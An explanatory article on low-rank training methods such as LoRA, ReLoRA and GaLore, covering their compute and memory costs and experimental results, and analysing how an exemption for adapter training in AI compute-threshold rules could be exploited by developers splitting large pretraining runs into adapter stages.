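# Low-rank pretraining (ReLoRA, GaLore and related methods) and the case for exempting adapter training from AI training limits

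## Adapter training and the reasons to exempt it

Low-rank pretraining is a family of methods for training a neural network from scratch with far less memory than ordinary training takes. Several of these methods build on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021 as a way to adjust a finished language model using fewer computing resources. LoRA leaves the finished model unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. ReLoRA, a later variant, trains a series of adapters and merges each into the model, so that the combined adjustments can train a model from scratch.

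Limits on AI training usually count the floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model and apply above a threshold. Drafters have good grounds for leaving adapter training out of the count, because most adapter jobs are tiny. But if the exemption covers adapters regardless of their purpose, a developer might record one very large training run as a long series of small adapter jobs.

### Weights, gradients and optimizer state

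A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through many layers, and most of the computation in each layer is multiplying the list by a weight matrix, a grid of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training. A matrix that takes in 4,096 numbers and outputs 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a number called the loss measures how wrong the prediction was.

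The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Suppose a model has a single weight, 3, which multiplies its input. For the input 2 it gives 6, but the right answer is 10, so the loss, measured as squared error, is 16. The gradient is −16, so raising the weight lowers the loss. Raising the weight by one hundredth of the gradient's size, to 3.16, lowers the loss to about 13.5. Real training does this for billions of weights at once and repeats it many thousands of times. The gradient of a weight matrix is another matrix of the same shape.

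Few large training runs update the weights with the raw gradient. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its past gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the size of the step. These averages are called the optimizer state, and they take up a lot of memory. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimate in *GaLore* that training a 7-billion-weight model takes at least 58 GB of memory, including 14 GB for the weights and 42 GB for the gradients and optimizer state. Most low-rank methods are designed to reduce the 42 GB.

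Pretraining is the long first phase of training, which starts from random weights and uses a vast body of text. It needs a large cluster for a long time, and Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026) observe in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* that only a small number of organizations can afford it. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights and continues training on a smaller, selected dataset. The two phases use the same basic operations, so a single training step can't be identified as one or the other. According to Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, the phases differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects.

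### Rank, and how LoRA uses it

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows. In a matrix with the rows (4, 5, 6), (8, 10, 12) and (12, 15, 18), the second row is twice the first and the third is three times the first, so the rank is 1. The matrix is the column (1, 2, 3) multiplied by the row (4, 5, 6), so six numbers are enough to write down all nine entries. If the 18 were a 19, the third row would not be a multiple of the first. The rank would then be 2, and one column and one row would not be enough.

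The saving is trivial for a grid of nine numbers, but it grows quickly with size. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) guessed that although the weights of a finished model may have full rank, the change needed to fine-tune it for a new task has a low rank. So they hold the original matrix W fixed and add the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The layer then computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. B starts at zero and A at random values, so the adapter BA has no effect at first. Training changes only the numbers in B and A.

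For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W and a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Together they hold 131,072 trainable numbers, 0.78% of the 16,777,216 in W. The optimizer state shrinks in the same proportion, because Adam keeps no averages for frozen weights. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB. Using a rank of 4 on two kinds of matrix, they also cut the file that stores the result from 350 GB to 35 MB.

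After training, the owner can keep the adapter separate, which lets one copy of the base weights serve many adapters but adds a little arithmetic per token. The owner can also merge the adapter by computing W + BA once and storing the sum. The merged matrix has the same shape as W and runs at the same speed. Someone who has BA can subtract it to recover W, and someone who has W can subtract W to find a difference of rank 16 at most. Someone who has only the merged matrix can't separate it into W and BA, but it may still hold a trace of how it was trained. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different internal structure.

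### What an adapter costs in computation

It is tempting to conclude that training 0.78% of the numbers takes about 0.78% of the computation. It takes about two thirds.

How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the standard rule that training takes 6 FLOP per weight per token. In the forward pass, the model multiplies an input by the weight and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the algorithm multiplies the error at the output by the same weight and adds again to pass the error to earlier layers, which takes another 2. Computing the gradient of the weight itself from the output error and the input takes 2 more.

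Training an adapter on a fixed base avoids most of the last 2 operations but none of the others. The token still has to go forward through W for the model to make a prediction, and the error still has to go back through W to reach the adapters in earlier layers. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts the operations matrix by matrix and gives the following result for the 4,096 by 4,096 example.

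| Millions of FLOP per token | Full-rank training | Rank-16 adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 33.55 | 33.82 |
| Passing the error back | 33.55 | 33.82 |
| Gradients of the trained numbers | 33.55 | 0.26 |
| Total | 100.66 | 67.90 |

Training the adapter takes 67.4% as much compute as ordinary training. In general, the share is 2/3 + 2r/d, where r is the adapter's rank and d is the width of the matrix, so the saving shrinks as the rank rises. For this matrix, the saving disappears at a rank of about 683, and above that an adapter takes more compute than ordinary training.

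Two details raise the real share. First, the 6-FLOP rule leaves out the step that compares tokens with one another, which has no weights of its own and takes just as much compute when the base is frozen. This step accounts for most of the compute only for very long texts, above roughly 32,000 tokens at this width. Second, many training programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass. As *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) points out, this repeats the product with the fixed weights. If the program recomputes everything, full training takes 8 FLOP and an adapter about 6, or three quarters as much.

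Measured training times vary more than the amount of arithmetic does. Hu and colleagues processed 43.1 tokens a second per chip on GPT-3 with LoRA and 32.5 without it, so LoRA took about a quarter less time per token. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, found the reverse on smaller models. A step on the 1.5-billion-weight GPT2-xl took about 222 milliseconds with LoRA and 177 with full fine-tuning. Ko attributes the difference to the chip having to process the adapter's small multiplications one after another. An inspector who measures jobs in chip-hours could therefore find an adapter job larger than its full-rank equivalent.

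Adapter training can use less compute per step but need more steps, so the saving over a whole run can be small. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), a 0.6-billion-weight model reached the same target with adapters as with full fine-tuning, but a rank-8 adapter needed 1.56 times as many steps and used 0.95 times the compute. A rank-64 adapter needed 1.13 times as many steps and used 0.85 times the compute. These figures are rough because each comes from a single run.

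### Why a rule-maker might leave adapters out

Adapter training saves only a third of the computation per token, so the first reason to treat it lightly is that people usually do it with little data. By the 6-FLOP rule, pretraining an 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Training an adapter for the same model on 10 million tokens takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁷, roughly two million times less. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning usually takes under 1% of pretraining compute, and sometimes under 0.01%. Almost all of the difference comes from the number of tokens, since training the adapter on all 15 trillion would take 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

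So many people train adapters that inspecting each one would also be impractical. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRAs, according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026). Image generation may produce even more. *Customization under Fire* (2026) repeats a figure of 868,069 adapters trained in a month on one site, Civitai. The figure comes from a vendor's case study and deserves some caution, but even if it is several times too high, inspecting every adapter would require a very large staff. At one hour per adapter, the reported number would occupy about 5,400 full-time inspectors.

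Paperwork would not fill the gap, because fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face name the model they came from, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025). Where records exist, they often span several generations. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces one IBM model to 146 descendants over five generations, many of them from volunteers. Chains of models, each built on the last, are normal there, and a rule that treated every chain as suspect would mostly catch hobbyists.

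The third reason is that the base model stays fixed, so any checks it went through still mostly apply to the adapted model, and a small adapter can change it only to a limited degree. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, read the settings of 7,051 public adapters for seven popular models and found a median rank of 16, with only 2.1% above 128. Thinking Machines trained adapters of ranks from 1 to 512 and found that they match full fine-tuning until the data exceed the adapter's capacity, after which learning slows. Pistillo and Villalobos hold that fine-tuning in most cases modulates a model's general abilities without adding much to them. They also see a drawback in counting all fine-tuning, because the total would include what developers do to align a model with human preferences.

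This third reason is weaker than it looks. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a case in which further training with a different mix of objectives drastically improved a model's results, using only 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and receives a score for each, is a bigger problem for the argument. Thinking Machines estimate that its common form yields about one bit of information per attempt. Their experiment on mathematics problems involved about 320,000 attempts, and a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-weight model has 3 million numbers in which to store the result. In their tests such adapters did as well as full fine-tuning, and in a larger experiment models trained either way learned to backtrack and check their own work. So a low rank does not guarantee a small change in what a model can do. An exemption on this ground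 also needs a cap on compute, even if nobody ever pretrains with adapters.

### Adapters that build a model

All of these reasons are based on how people mostly use adapters, which is on finished models with modest amounts of data. They may not hold when someone uses adapters to pretrain a model.

Li and colleagues describe LoRA variants used in every phase of a model's life, including pretraining. In each stage of ReLoRA, the adapter trains on a fixed base. The stage ends when the adapter is merged into the base, and the next stage starts from the changed base. GaLore, another low-rank method, has no adapter. It compresses the gradients and changes every weight directly, so it may fall outside an adapter exemption, depending on the wording.

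Adapter-based pretraining also weakens the other reasons for an exemption. Building a capable model this way takes as much data as pretraining, so the run would use a very large amount of compute even at two thirds of what full training needs. The number of hobbyists who train adapters doesn't justify exempting such runs either, because few organizations have the hardware for them and inspecting those few is feasible. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that policy should separate legitimate fine-tuning from what they call "disguised model retraining". Adapter-based pretraining would be a clear example of the latter, provided that it works well enough to be worth using.

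However, developers can split a training run into pieces without a low-rank method. Large runs often stop and restart. According to *MoFa* (2025), when Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the system had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. To recover from such failures, developers regularly save a copy of the weights, the optimizer state and the seeds of the random number generators, and resume from the latest copy. The optimizer state makes up most of each copy, and *DataStates-LLM* (2026) treats it as essential for a successful restart.

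Mitra (2026), in *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?*, argues that pausing a training run loses nothing, because the next step depends on the current weights, the optimizer state, the step size and the next batch of data, and a pause changes none of them. In a test with a small GPT-2-style model, interrupted runs that restored everything finished with the same perplexity as uninterrupted ones, 24.86 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Runs that discarded the optimizer state at frequent short pauses finished at 25.61. A developer could therefore split a full-rank run into a hundred jobs that each restore the full state, without losing quality. Passing on only the weights, so that each job looked like a fresh fine-tune of someone else's finished model, would reduce quality slightly, judging by Mitra's small test.

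A rule that counts compute job by job has this loophole with or without low-rank methods, and the remedy is to add up the compute from all the jobs. Low-rank methods might give the developer a claim to the exemption. A hundred full-rank jobs can each change every weight, so none qualifies as adapter training, and an authority that adds them up gets the true total. If the developer instead runs a hundred adapter stages, each trains under 1% of the parameters on a base model that stays fixed until the merge. A carelessly worded exemption, read literally, would leave every stage out of the total.

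## ReLoRA: building a model by merging adapters repeatedly

A single LoRA adapter works poorly for training a model from random weights. In *ReLoRA*, Lialin, Muckatira and colleagues (2023) trained a 130-million-weight model this way and reached a perplexity of 34.17, against 23.65 for full-rank training. The same model reached 25.04 when they first used ordinary training, then merged the adapter into the base every few thousand steps and started a new one.

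### The algorithm step by step

For the weight matrices inside the model's layers, ReLoRA works as follows.

1. Train the whole model in the ordinary way for a while. This warm start usually took about a quarter of all steps.
2. Freeze each weight matrix W and add an adapter BA beside it, with random numbers in A and zeros in B.
3. Train the adapters for one stage, typically 2,000 to 5,000 steps, while W stays fixed.
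4. Merge by replacing W with W + sBA, where s is a fixed scaling factor.
5. Restart the adapter by filling A with new random numbers and setting B back to zero.
6. Set about 99% of the adapter's optimizer state to zero, keeping only the largest entries.
7. Drop the learning rate (the number that multiplies every update) to zero, let it climb back over 50 to 100 steps, and return to step 3.

ReLoRA resets the optimizer at each merge because Adam's averages change gradually. They keep between 90% and 99.9% of their old value at each step, so just after a merge they still reflect the old adapter's gradients. Without a reset, they would push the new adapter in the same directions, and the new stage would add little. But a sudden reset can make the loss shoot up, so the learning rate has to drop to zero at every restart and then climb back to the smooth, slowly falling curve used in ordinary training.

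The reset also makes a ReLoRA run easy to split into separate jobs. Mitra's full-rank runs lost a little quality without their optimizer state, but ReLoRA deliberately discards nearly all of the adapters' state, and Lialin and colleagues found that results did not depend strongly on the exact share discarded as long as it was above 90%. A developer could end a job at each merge and pass on little more than the merged weights, so that the next job looked like a fine-tune of a finished model. The only useful state lost would be the optimizer state for the few layers that ReLoRA trains in full.

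### What each step contributes

Lialin and colleagues tested the steps on the 130-million-weight model by leaving some of them out.

| Merge and restart | Optimizer reset | Learning-rate drop | Warm start | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | 34.17 |
| yes | no | no | no | 34.25 |
| yes | no | yes | no | 34.29 |
| yes | yes | no | no | diverged |
| yes | yes | yes | no | 29.77 |
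| no | no | no | yes | 25.46 |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 25.04 |

Merging and restarting did not help on its own, because the old optimizer state pushed each new adapter in the same directions as the previous one. Adding the learning-rate drop didn't help either. Adding the optimizer reset without the drop made training diverge, meaning that the loss grew out of control. Combining restarts, the reset and the learning-rate drop lowered perplexity to 29.77.

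The warm start mattered far more. By the time it ended, the model's perplexity was 27.03, already better than that of any run without a warm start. From there, training a single adapter without merging lowered perplexity to 25.46, while repeated merging lowered it to 25.04. ReLoRA's adapter phase therefore improved perplexity by 1.99, whereas ordinary training over the same steps would have improved it by 3.38. Repeated merging, which distinguishes ReLoRA from LoRA, accounts for only 0.42 of the 1.99. It contributed more in the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, where its advantage over a single adapter grew from 0.56 at step 15,000 to 0.96 at step 30,000.

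No run combined the warm start with only some of the other steps, so it is unclear how much the reset and the learning-rate drop matter after a warm start. More frequent merging gave worse results. A variant called Online ReLoRA merged about every 100 steps but reset the optimizer only every 2,000 to 5,000. With this variant, the 1.3-billion-weight model had a perplexity of 17.80 after 25,000 steps, against 17.36 with ordinary ReLoRA.

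### How low-rank changes add up

ReLoRA relies on the fact that the sum of two matrices can have a higher rank than either one, up to the limit rank(X + Y) ≤ rank X + rank Y. Let X have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and let Y have the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Each has rank 1. Their sum has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are independent, so its rank is 2. If Y had the rows (3, 0) and (0, 0) instead, the sum would have the rows (4, 0) and (0, 0), and its rank would still be 1. The rank of the sum falls below the limit when the directions of the two matrices overlap.

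The rank of a sum of matrices is at most the sum of their ranks, so N merges of rank-r adapters can change the weight matrix W by a matrix of rank at most Nr. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and adapters of rank 128, a full-rank change takes at least 32 merges, because 31 can reach a rank of at most 3,968.

The total change to W reaches the maximum rank of 4,096 only if the 32 stages don't overlap. Setting the 32 B matrices side by side gives one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and stacking the 32 A matrices gives another. The total change is the product of the two (times the scaling factor), so it has full rank only if all the columns of the first matrix and all the rows of the second are independent. One redundant column would reduce the rank to 4,095.

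Exact overlap is unlikely, since every A starts from new random numbers. Near overlap is a bigger worry, because each B is trained on the same kind of data as the last. The rank doesn't reveal it, because a direction adds 1 to the rank even if the matrix has almost no effect along it. Researchers therefore look at singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its directions.

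Lialin and colleagues did this for a 350-million-weight model, comparing the weights at the end of the warm start with those at the end of training. With one adapter, most singular values of the change were close to zero and a few were very large. With ReLoRA, many more lay between 0.1 and 1, as in full-rank training. The change still could not have had full rank, because the matrices were 1,024 wide and three stages at rank 128 give a total rank of at most 384.

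Later measurements are less encouraging, and show that repeated merging does not by itself keep the effective rank of the weights high. The effective rank is high when a matrix spreads its action evenly over many directions. In *Investigating ReLoRA*, Weiss, Africa and colleagues (2025) trained models of 11 and 66 million weights with rank-16 adapters, merging every 2,000 steps. In the larger model, the effective rank fell steadily under ReLoRA and stayed flat under full-rank training. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) also found a lower effective rank under ReLoRA than under full-rank training, at 350 million weights, though ReLoRA did better than two methods that build the weights from low-rank pieces. Neither team used a warm start, and each trained only one model per setting.

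Lialin and colleagues speculate that ReLoRA works because training is "locally low-rank": over a long run the weights change in very many directions, but over a short stretch a low-rank change comes close to what full training would do. If they are right, a developer loses little by training only 128 directions at a time, as long as the set changes often enough.

### The original experiments

Lialin and colleagues trained models of five sizes on C4, a large collection of web text, and used adapters of rank 128 throughout their main comparison.

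| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Numbers trained under ReLoRA | Perplexity, full-rank | Perplexity, ReLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 1.2 billion | 43 million | 33.81 | 34.46 |
| 130 million | 2.6 billion | 72 million | 23.65 | 25.04 |
| 250 million | 6.8 billion | 99 million | 22.39 | 22.48 |
| 350 million | 6.8 billion | 125 million | 18.66 | 19.32 |
| 1.3 billion | 23.1 billion | 250 million | 16.83 | 17.27 |

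ReLoRA came close to full-rank training at every size but never matched it. It easily beat training a smaller model, which is the other way to train fewer weights. An ordinary model with 250 million weights reached only 21.73 on the largest dataset. After fine-tuning on a set of language tasks called GLUE, the 350-million-weight model pretrained with ReLoRA scored 73.1 on average, compared with 73.5 for the one pretrained at full rank.

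The ReLoRA paper concluded that the method becomes more efficient as models grow, but its perplexity results support this only weakly. From the smallest model to the largest, the gap to full-rank training is 0.65, 1.39, 0.09, 0.66 and 0.44, with no clear trend. Shivagunde and colleagues, who include three of ReLoRA's four authors, point out that papers in this field, including ReLoRA, compared methods on single runs, so some of the variation may be chance. The runs were also small. By the 6-FLOP rule, full-rank training of the largest model takes about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/4,000 of the compute needed to train an 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens.

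*ReLoRA*, published in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, reported saving up to 5.5 GB of memory per chip and training 9 to 40% faster. The memory figure comes from the 1.3-billion-weight model, which needed 22.3 GB per chip instead of 27.8. The speedup depended heavily on the hardware. On eight A100 data-center chips, the whole run, including the warm start, took 86 hours instead of 93.5. On six cheaper A6000 cards, the researchers estimated 119 hours instead of 152. They attributed the difference to memory speed, since a card with slow memory gains more from having fewer numbers to update.

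Little of this gain can come from doing less arithmetic. Training an adapter of rank r on a matrix of width d takes 2/3 + 2r/d of the full-rank computation. At rank 128 and a width of 768, as in the 250-million-weight model, that fraction is exactly 1, so the adapter stages save no computation on those matrices. At the largest model's width of 2,048, they save about 21%. Much of the practical benefit comes from using less memory, which lets each chip process more text at once. A large developer with fast chips and plenty of memory would gain less from ReLoRA than a small one, unless an exemption gave it a legal reason to use the method.

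Because W stays frozen for a whole stage, a developer can save more memory by rounding its weights to fewer bits. Lialin and colleagues suggested this, and Loeschcke, Toftrup and colleagues built a method around it in *LoQT* (2024). The method periodically merges adapters into the rounded weights, and they used it to train models of up to 7 billion weights on a single chip with 24 GB of memory.

### The parts trained in full

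In the 250-million-weight model, ReLoRA trained 99 million weights at a time, about 40% of the total. Fine-tuning with an adapter typically trains under 1%.

ReLoRA put no adapters on the layers at either end of the model. The embedding layer turns each token into a list of numbers, and the output layer turns the last list into a score for every possible next token. ReLoRA trained both in full, along with the small normalization layers that keep the numbers in a workable range. If the vocabulary had about 32,000 tokens, which was common for models of this design, the embedding and output layers each held about 24.6 million weights, and together they made up about half of the 99 million trained weights.

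The adapters account for most of the other half, because a rank-128 adapter for a matrix only 768 wide has a third as many numbers as the matrix itself. This share falls as models get wider, to 6.25% at a width of 4,096. In the 1.3-billion-weight model, the weights ReLoRA trained, including the end layers, came to 19% of the total.

Strictly speaking, the 2023 version was not adapter training, which leaves all the base weights fixed, because its embedding and output weights changed at every step. An exemption would not have covered any stage of it if the exemption required every original weight to stay frozen during a job, or if it capped the trained share at 1%. To qualify, a developer could freeze the embedding and output layers after the warm start or give them their own adapters, and could lower the rank. The original experiments do not show how much freezing those layers would hurt performance,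 but they suggest that rank matters less than one might expect. In a short test on the 1.3-billion-weight model, rank 128 gave a perplexity of 19.16 and rank 512 gave 19.00.

### The warm start and the size of the loophole

The warm start is ordinary pretraining, so an adapter exemption would not cover it, and its compute would count toward a training limit. This gives more protection if the warm start has to be long.

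Suppose the warm start takes a quarter of the tokens. A developer could use the whole compute limit on the warm start, then train on three times as many tokens in exempt adapter stages. The finished model would have been trained on as much text as in an ordinary run at four times the limit. For the 8-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the authority would count 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP and miss roughly another 3.9 × 10²³. If the warm start took a third of the tokens, the multiple would be three, and if it took a hundredth, the multiple would be a hundred.

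The original experiments suggest that ReLoRA works best after a long warm start of ordinary training. Lialin and colleagues tried warm starts of 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps on the 1.3-billion-weight model, and their best run used 10,000, a third of its 30,000 steps. At step 15,000, that run had a perplexity of 17.94, close to the 17.67 of full-rank training. The rank-128 run, which had a 5,000-step warm start, reached 19.16 at the same step. Its settings may have differed in other ways, but the gap of 1.2 suggests that halving the warm start hurt performance, at least early on.

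Later researchers treat the warm start as a weakness of the method. *GaLore 2* (2025) describes it as necessary for ReLoRA to match ordinary training, and Zhou, Wang and Xu (2024), in *SwitchLoRA*, object that a third of the steps still have to be full-rank. Without the warm start, ReLoRA still produces a working model, but a worse one. Zhao and colleagues got a perplexity of 18.33 for a ReLoRA model with 1 billion weights, against 15.56 for full-rank training. *On the Duality between Gradient Transformations and Adapters* (2025) calls pretraining by repeated merging "reasonably performant". A developer under a strict limit might accept the loss in quality.

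It is also unclear whether a bigger run needs the same share of ordinary training or only the same amount. The 10,000-step warm start covered about 7.9 billion tokens. If every run needs the same share, a third, the loophole triples the amount of training a developer can do under the limit. If 7.9 billion tokens were enough for any model, the warm start would be only about 0.05% of a 15-trillion-token run, and the limit would hardly restrict developers.

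The likely reason a warm start is needed gives some support to the second possibility. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that the weights use all their directions at the start of training and fewer as it goes on, so a low-rank method does the most harm early. The right time to switch to low-rank training would then depend on how far training has settled. *PreLoRA* (2025) applies this idea to image models, using measures of convergence to decide when to switch from full training to adapters. It also trains the base weights and adapters together for a while before freezing the base. None of these experiments is large enough to show how the required warm start grows with model size.

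A developer could avoid the warm start by starting from someone else's published model, and its own records would then contain no full-rank phase. Lialin and colleagues list continued pretraining of existing large models as a next step for ReLoRA. A better algorithm could also make the warm start unnecessary. In SwitchLoRA, Zhou and colleagues replace a few columns of B or rows of A at a time and reset only the matching optimizer state. They use the method from the first step, and their 1.3-billion-weight model reached a perplexity of 15.01, against 15.23 for full-rank training. A drafter should therefore not count on the warm start to keep most of a run inside the limit.

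### The merge

The matrices with adapters change only when the developer merges the adapters into them. Merging involves only multiplication and addition, with no data, loss or gradient, so it is not training in any usual sense.

Merging an adapter takes negligible computation. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 128, a merge takes about 4.3 billion FLOP, as much as training the adapter on 59 tokens. A 5,000-step stage at the batch size of the 1.3-billion-weight run covers 3.9 billion tokens, so the merge would account for about one part in 67 million of the stage's computation. A merge would not show up as a separate event under any limit based on FLOP.

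A developer could even put off the merge indefinitely, leaving W untouched and keeping all 32 adapters beside it, and the model would work the same way. But the adapters would together hold twice as many numbers as W, and running each token through all of them would triple the arithmetic of the forward pass. A ban on merging would therefore increase the memory and computation needed for this kind of pretraining without making it impossible.

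Such a ban would do little harm to the quality of ordinary users' models. When Lialin and colleagues used ReLoRA to fine-tune finished models, it did slightly worse than plain LoRA, scoring 84.6 against 85.2 on GLUE with one model and 87.5 against 88.0 with a larger one. Someone who only wants to adapt a model therefore has little reason to merge and restart within a single project. Merging once at the end is common, though, and other people often fine-tune the merged model further.

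The merge also doesn't change the model's behavior. Just before it, a layer computes Wx + sBAx. Just after it, the layer computes (W + sBA)x, which is the same apart from rounding, and the new adapter adds nothing because its B is zero. W therefore changes only at merges, after training has already changed the model's behavior. If a rule depends on whether a job trained the base weights, a developer with adapters on every layer can say that no stage did, because the base was frozen, and that no merge did, because merging involves no training.

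## GaLore: low-rank gradients that change every weight

ReLoRA leaves most of the base weights frozen between merges. GaLore, which Zhao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, changes every weight at every step, as ordinary training does, and adds no matrices to the model. It saves memory by running Adam on a compressed version of the gradient, and it needs no warm start. An exemption for adapter training would not cover GaLore as people usually run it, but a developer can rewrite almost the same computation as a series of adapters.

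### The algorithm step by step

GaLore compresses a gradient by keeping only its strongest directions. Suppose the gradient of a small weight matrix has the rows (3, 6) and (4, 8). Both columns are multiples of (3, 4), so the rank is 1, and the only direction is (0.6, 0.8), which is (3, 4) scaled to length 1. Projecting a column onto this direction means multiplying its entries by 0.6 and 0.8 and adding the results, which gives 5 for the first column and 10 for the second. The projection therefore replaces four numbers with two. Multiplying (0.6, 0.8) by 5 and then by 10 restores both columns exactly.

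Real gradients have many directions, and GaLore keeps r of them. For an m × n weight matrix W with m ≤ n, it works as follows.

1. Run the forward and backward passes and compute the full gradient G, which has the same shape as W.
2. At the first step, and about every 200 steps after that, find the r strongest directions of G by singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of splitting a matrix into directions ordered by strength. Store them as the columns of a matrix P.
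3. Project the gradient onto these directions by computing PᵀG, which has r rows instead of m.
4. Give the small matrix to Adam, which keeps its two running averages only for the small matrix's entries.
5. Multiply Adam's output by P to bring it back to full size.
6. Subtract the result from W, scaled by the learning rate η and a fixed factor α.

In one line, the update is W ← W − ηα P · Adam(PᵀG).

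Between refreshes of P, GaLore discards any part of the gradient outside the chosen directions. If the next gradient in the small example has the rows (3, 6) and (4, 9), projecting it onto the old direction gives 5 and 10.8. Projecting back gives the rows (3, 6.48) and (4, 8.64), so the second column has lost (−0.48, 0.36). All four weights still change, but each column can move only along the old direction.

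If P never changed, the total change to W could never exceed rank r. When P is refreshed, the ranks of successive changes can add up, as in ReLoRA. At a rank of 1,024, the total change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can reach full rank after four periods of 200 steps. Zhao and colleagues' longest run had 750 such periods. They found that refresh intervals from 50 to 1,000 steps made little difference. Refreshing too often takes extra time and disrupts Adam's averages, while refreshing too rarely wastes steps on directions that no longer matter.

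GaLore treats only the matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers this way, and ordinary Adam trains the rest of the model.

### Why a gradient might have low rank

Zhao and colleagues prove that gradients become low-rank during training for a class of simplified networks. In these networks, the gradient has the form A − BWC, averaged over the examples in a batch, where W is the weight matrix and A, B and C depend on the data. Each training step changes W in a way that shrinks the gradient, faster along some directions than others. Suppose a gradient has two equally strong parts, and one shrinks by 10% per step and the other by 1%. After 100 steps, the first is down to 0.003% of its original size and the second to 37%, so the remaining gradient lies almost entirely along the second direction.

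The proof makes strong assumptions. A, B and C have to stay constant from some point on, which is roughly true at best and only for a while, and training has to use raw gradients instead of Adam. The proof doesn't cover transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models. Zhao and colleagues give a separate argument for one type of matrix in a transformer, but it assumes that the embeddings are fixed and the layer has no nonlinear step. The guarantee is also loose, because their general result only limits the gradient's stable rank, a rough count of its strong directions, to half the width of the matrix. For a width of 4,096, that is 2,048, twice the rank they used.

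A second theorem in the GaLore paper shows that the method makes progress within a fixed set of directions. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't show the finished model will be good.

Measurements on real models support a weaker version of the theory. In *No Subspace to Track*, Thomas (2026) examined gradients in Pythia, a family of open language models, and found a few very strong directions followed by a long, smooth tail. At most about 20 directions accounted for half of the gradient's squared size. There was no sharp drop around rank 128, where GaLore would cut, and each singular value there was only about 0.5% larger than the next.

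Thomas then split a single batch in two and computed the 128 strongest directions for each half. The two sets were 73% of the maximum possible distance apart, almost the same as the 74% between sets computed a full refresh interval apart. Most of the change at a refresh is therefore sampling noise, and only about 39 of the 128 directions were reproducible. Thomas concludes that GaLore works because any such set captures a fairly constant share of the gradient, not because it follows a stable set of important directions.

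If that is right, choosing the directions at random should work nearly as well. *On the Duality between Gradient Transformations and Adapters* reports that random projections did about as well as SVD in models of 200 million and 1.3 billion weights. But *GaLore 2*, a follow-up by a team that includes two of GaLore's creators, reports that random projections did much worse.

Thomas's finding also matters for splitting a run into separate jobs. Adam's average of squared gradients reaches back about 1,000 steps, but GaLore changes directions every 200 steps, so much of the stored average describes directions no longer in use. Thomas got better results from a variant that converts the averages to the new directions at each refresh. In plain GaLore, the old averages are least useful just after a refresh, so a developer who ended each job at a refresh and passed on only the weights would probably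 lose little.

### The memory GaLore saves

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at a rank of 1,024, GaLore shrinks Adam's averages from 33.6 million numbers to 8.4 million. It also has to store P, which brings its optimizer state to 12.6 million numbers, 62.5% less than Adam's. An adapter of the same rank needs more memory than GaLore because both of its matrices are trainable and each needs its own averages.

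| Millions of numbers stored | Ordinary Adam | GaLore | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, including any adapter | 16.8 | 16.8 | 25.2 |
| Projection matrix P | 0 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Adam's averages | 33.6 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| Total | 50.3 | 29.4 | 41.9 |

The table leaves out the gradient, which GaLore still computes at full size. To avoid storing the gradients of all layers at once, Zhao and colleagues update each layer as soon as its gradient is ready and then discard it. This method doesn't depend on low rank, and in their 7-billion-weight model it saved more memory than the projection did (13.5 GB versus 9.6 GB), compared with 8-bit Adam, which stores the averages at lower precision.

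GaLore can save little memory on a cluster, where developers already spread weights and optimizer state across many chips. *GaLore 2* reports that, for an 8-billion-weight model split across two chips, GaLore needed 72.8 GB per chip, 6% less than the 77.6 GB ordinary Adam needed. A large developer therefore has less reason to use GaLore than someone with a single card.

### The computation it does not save

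Computing weight gradients accounts for a third of all training arithmetic. An adapter avoids most of this work, but GaLore still does all of it. In its operation count for Fira, a method built on GaLore, *Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization* (2026) includes the same full weight gradient that ordinary training computes.

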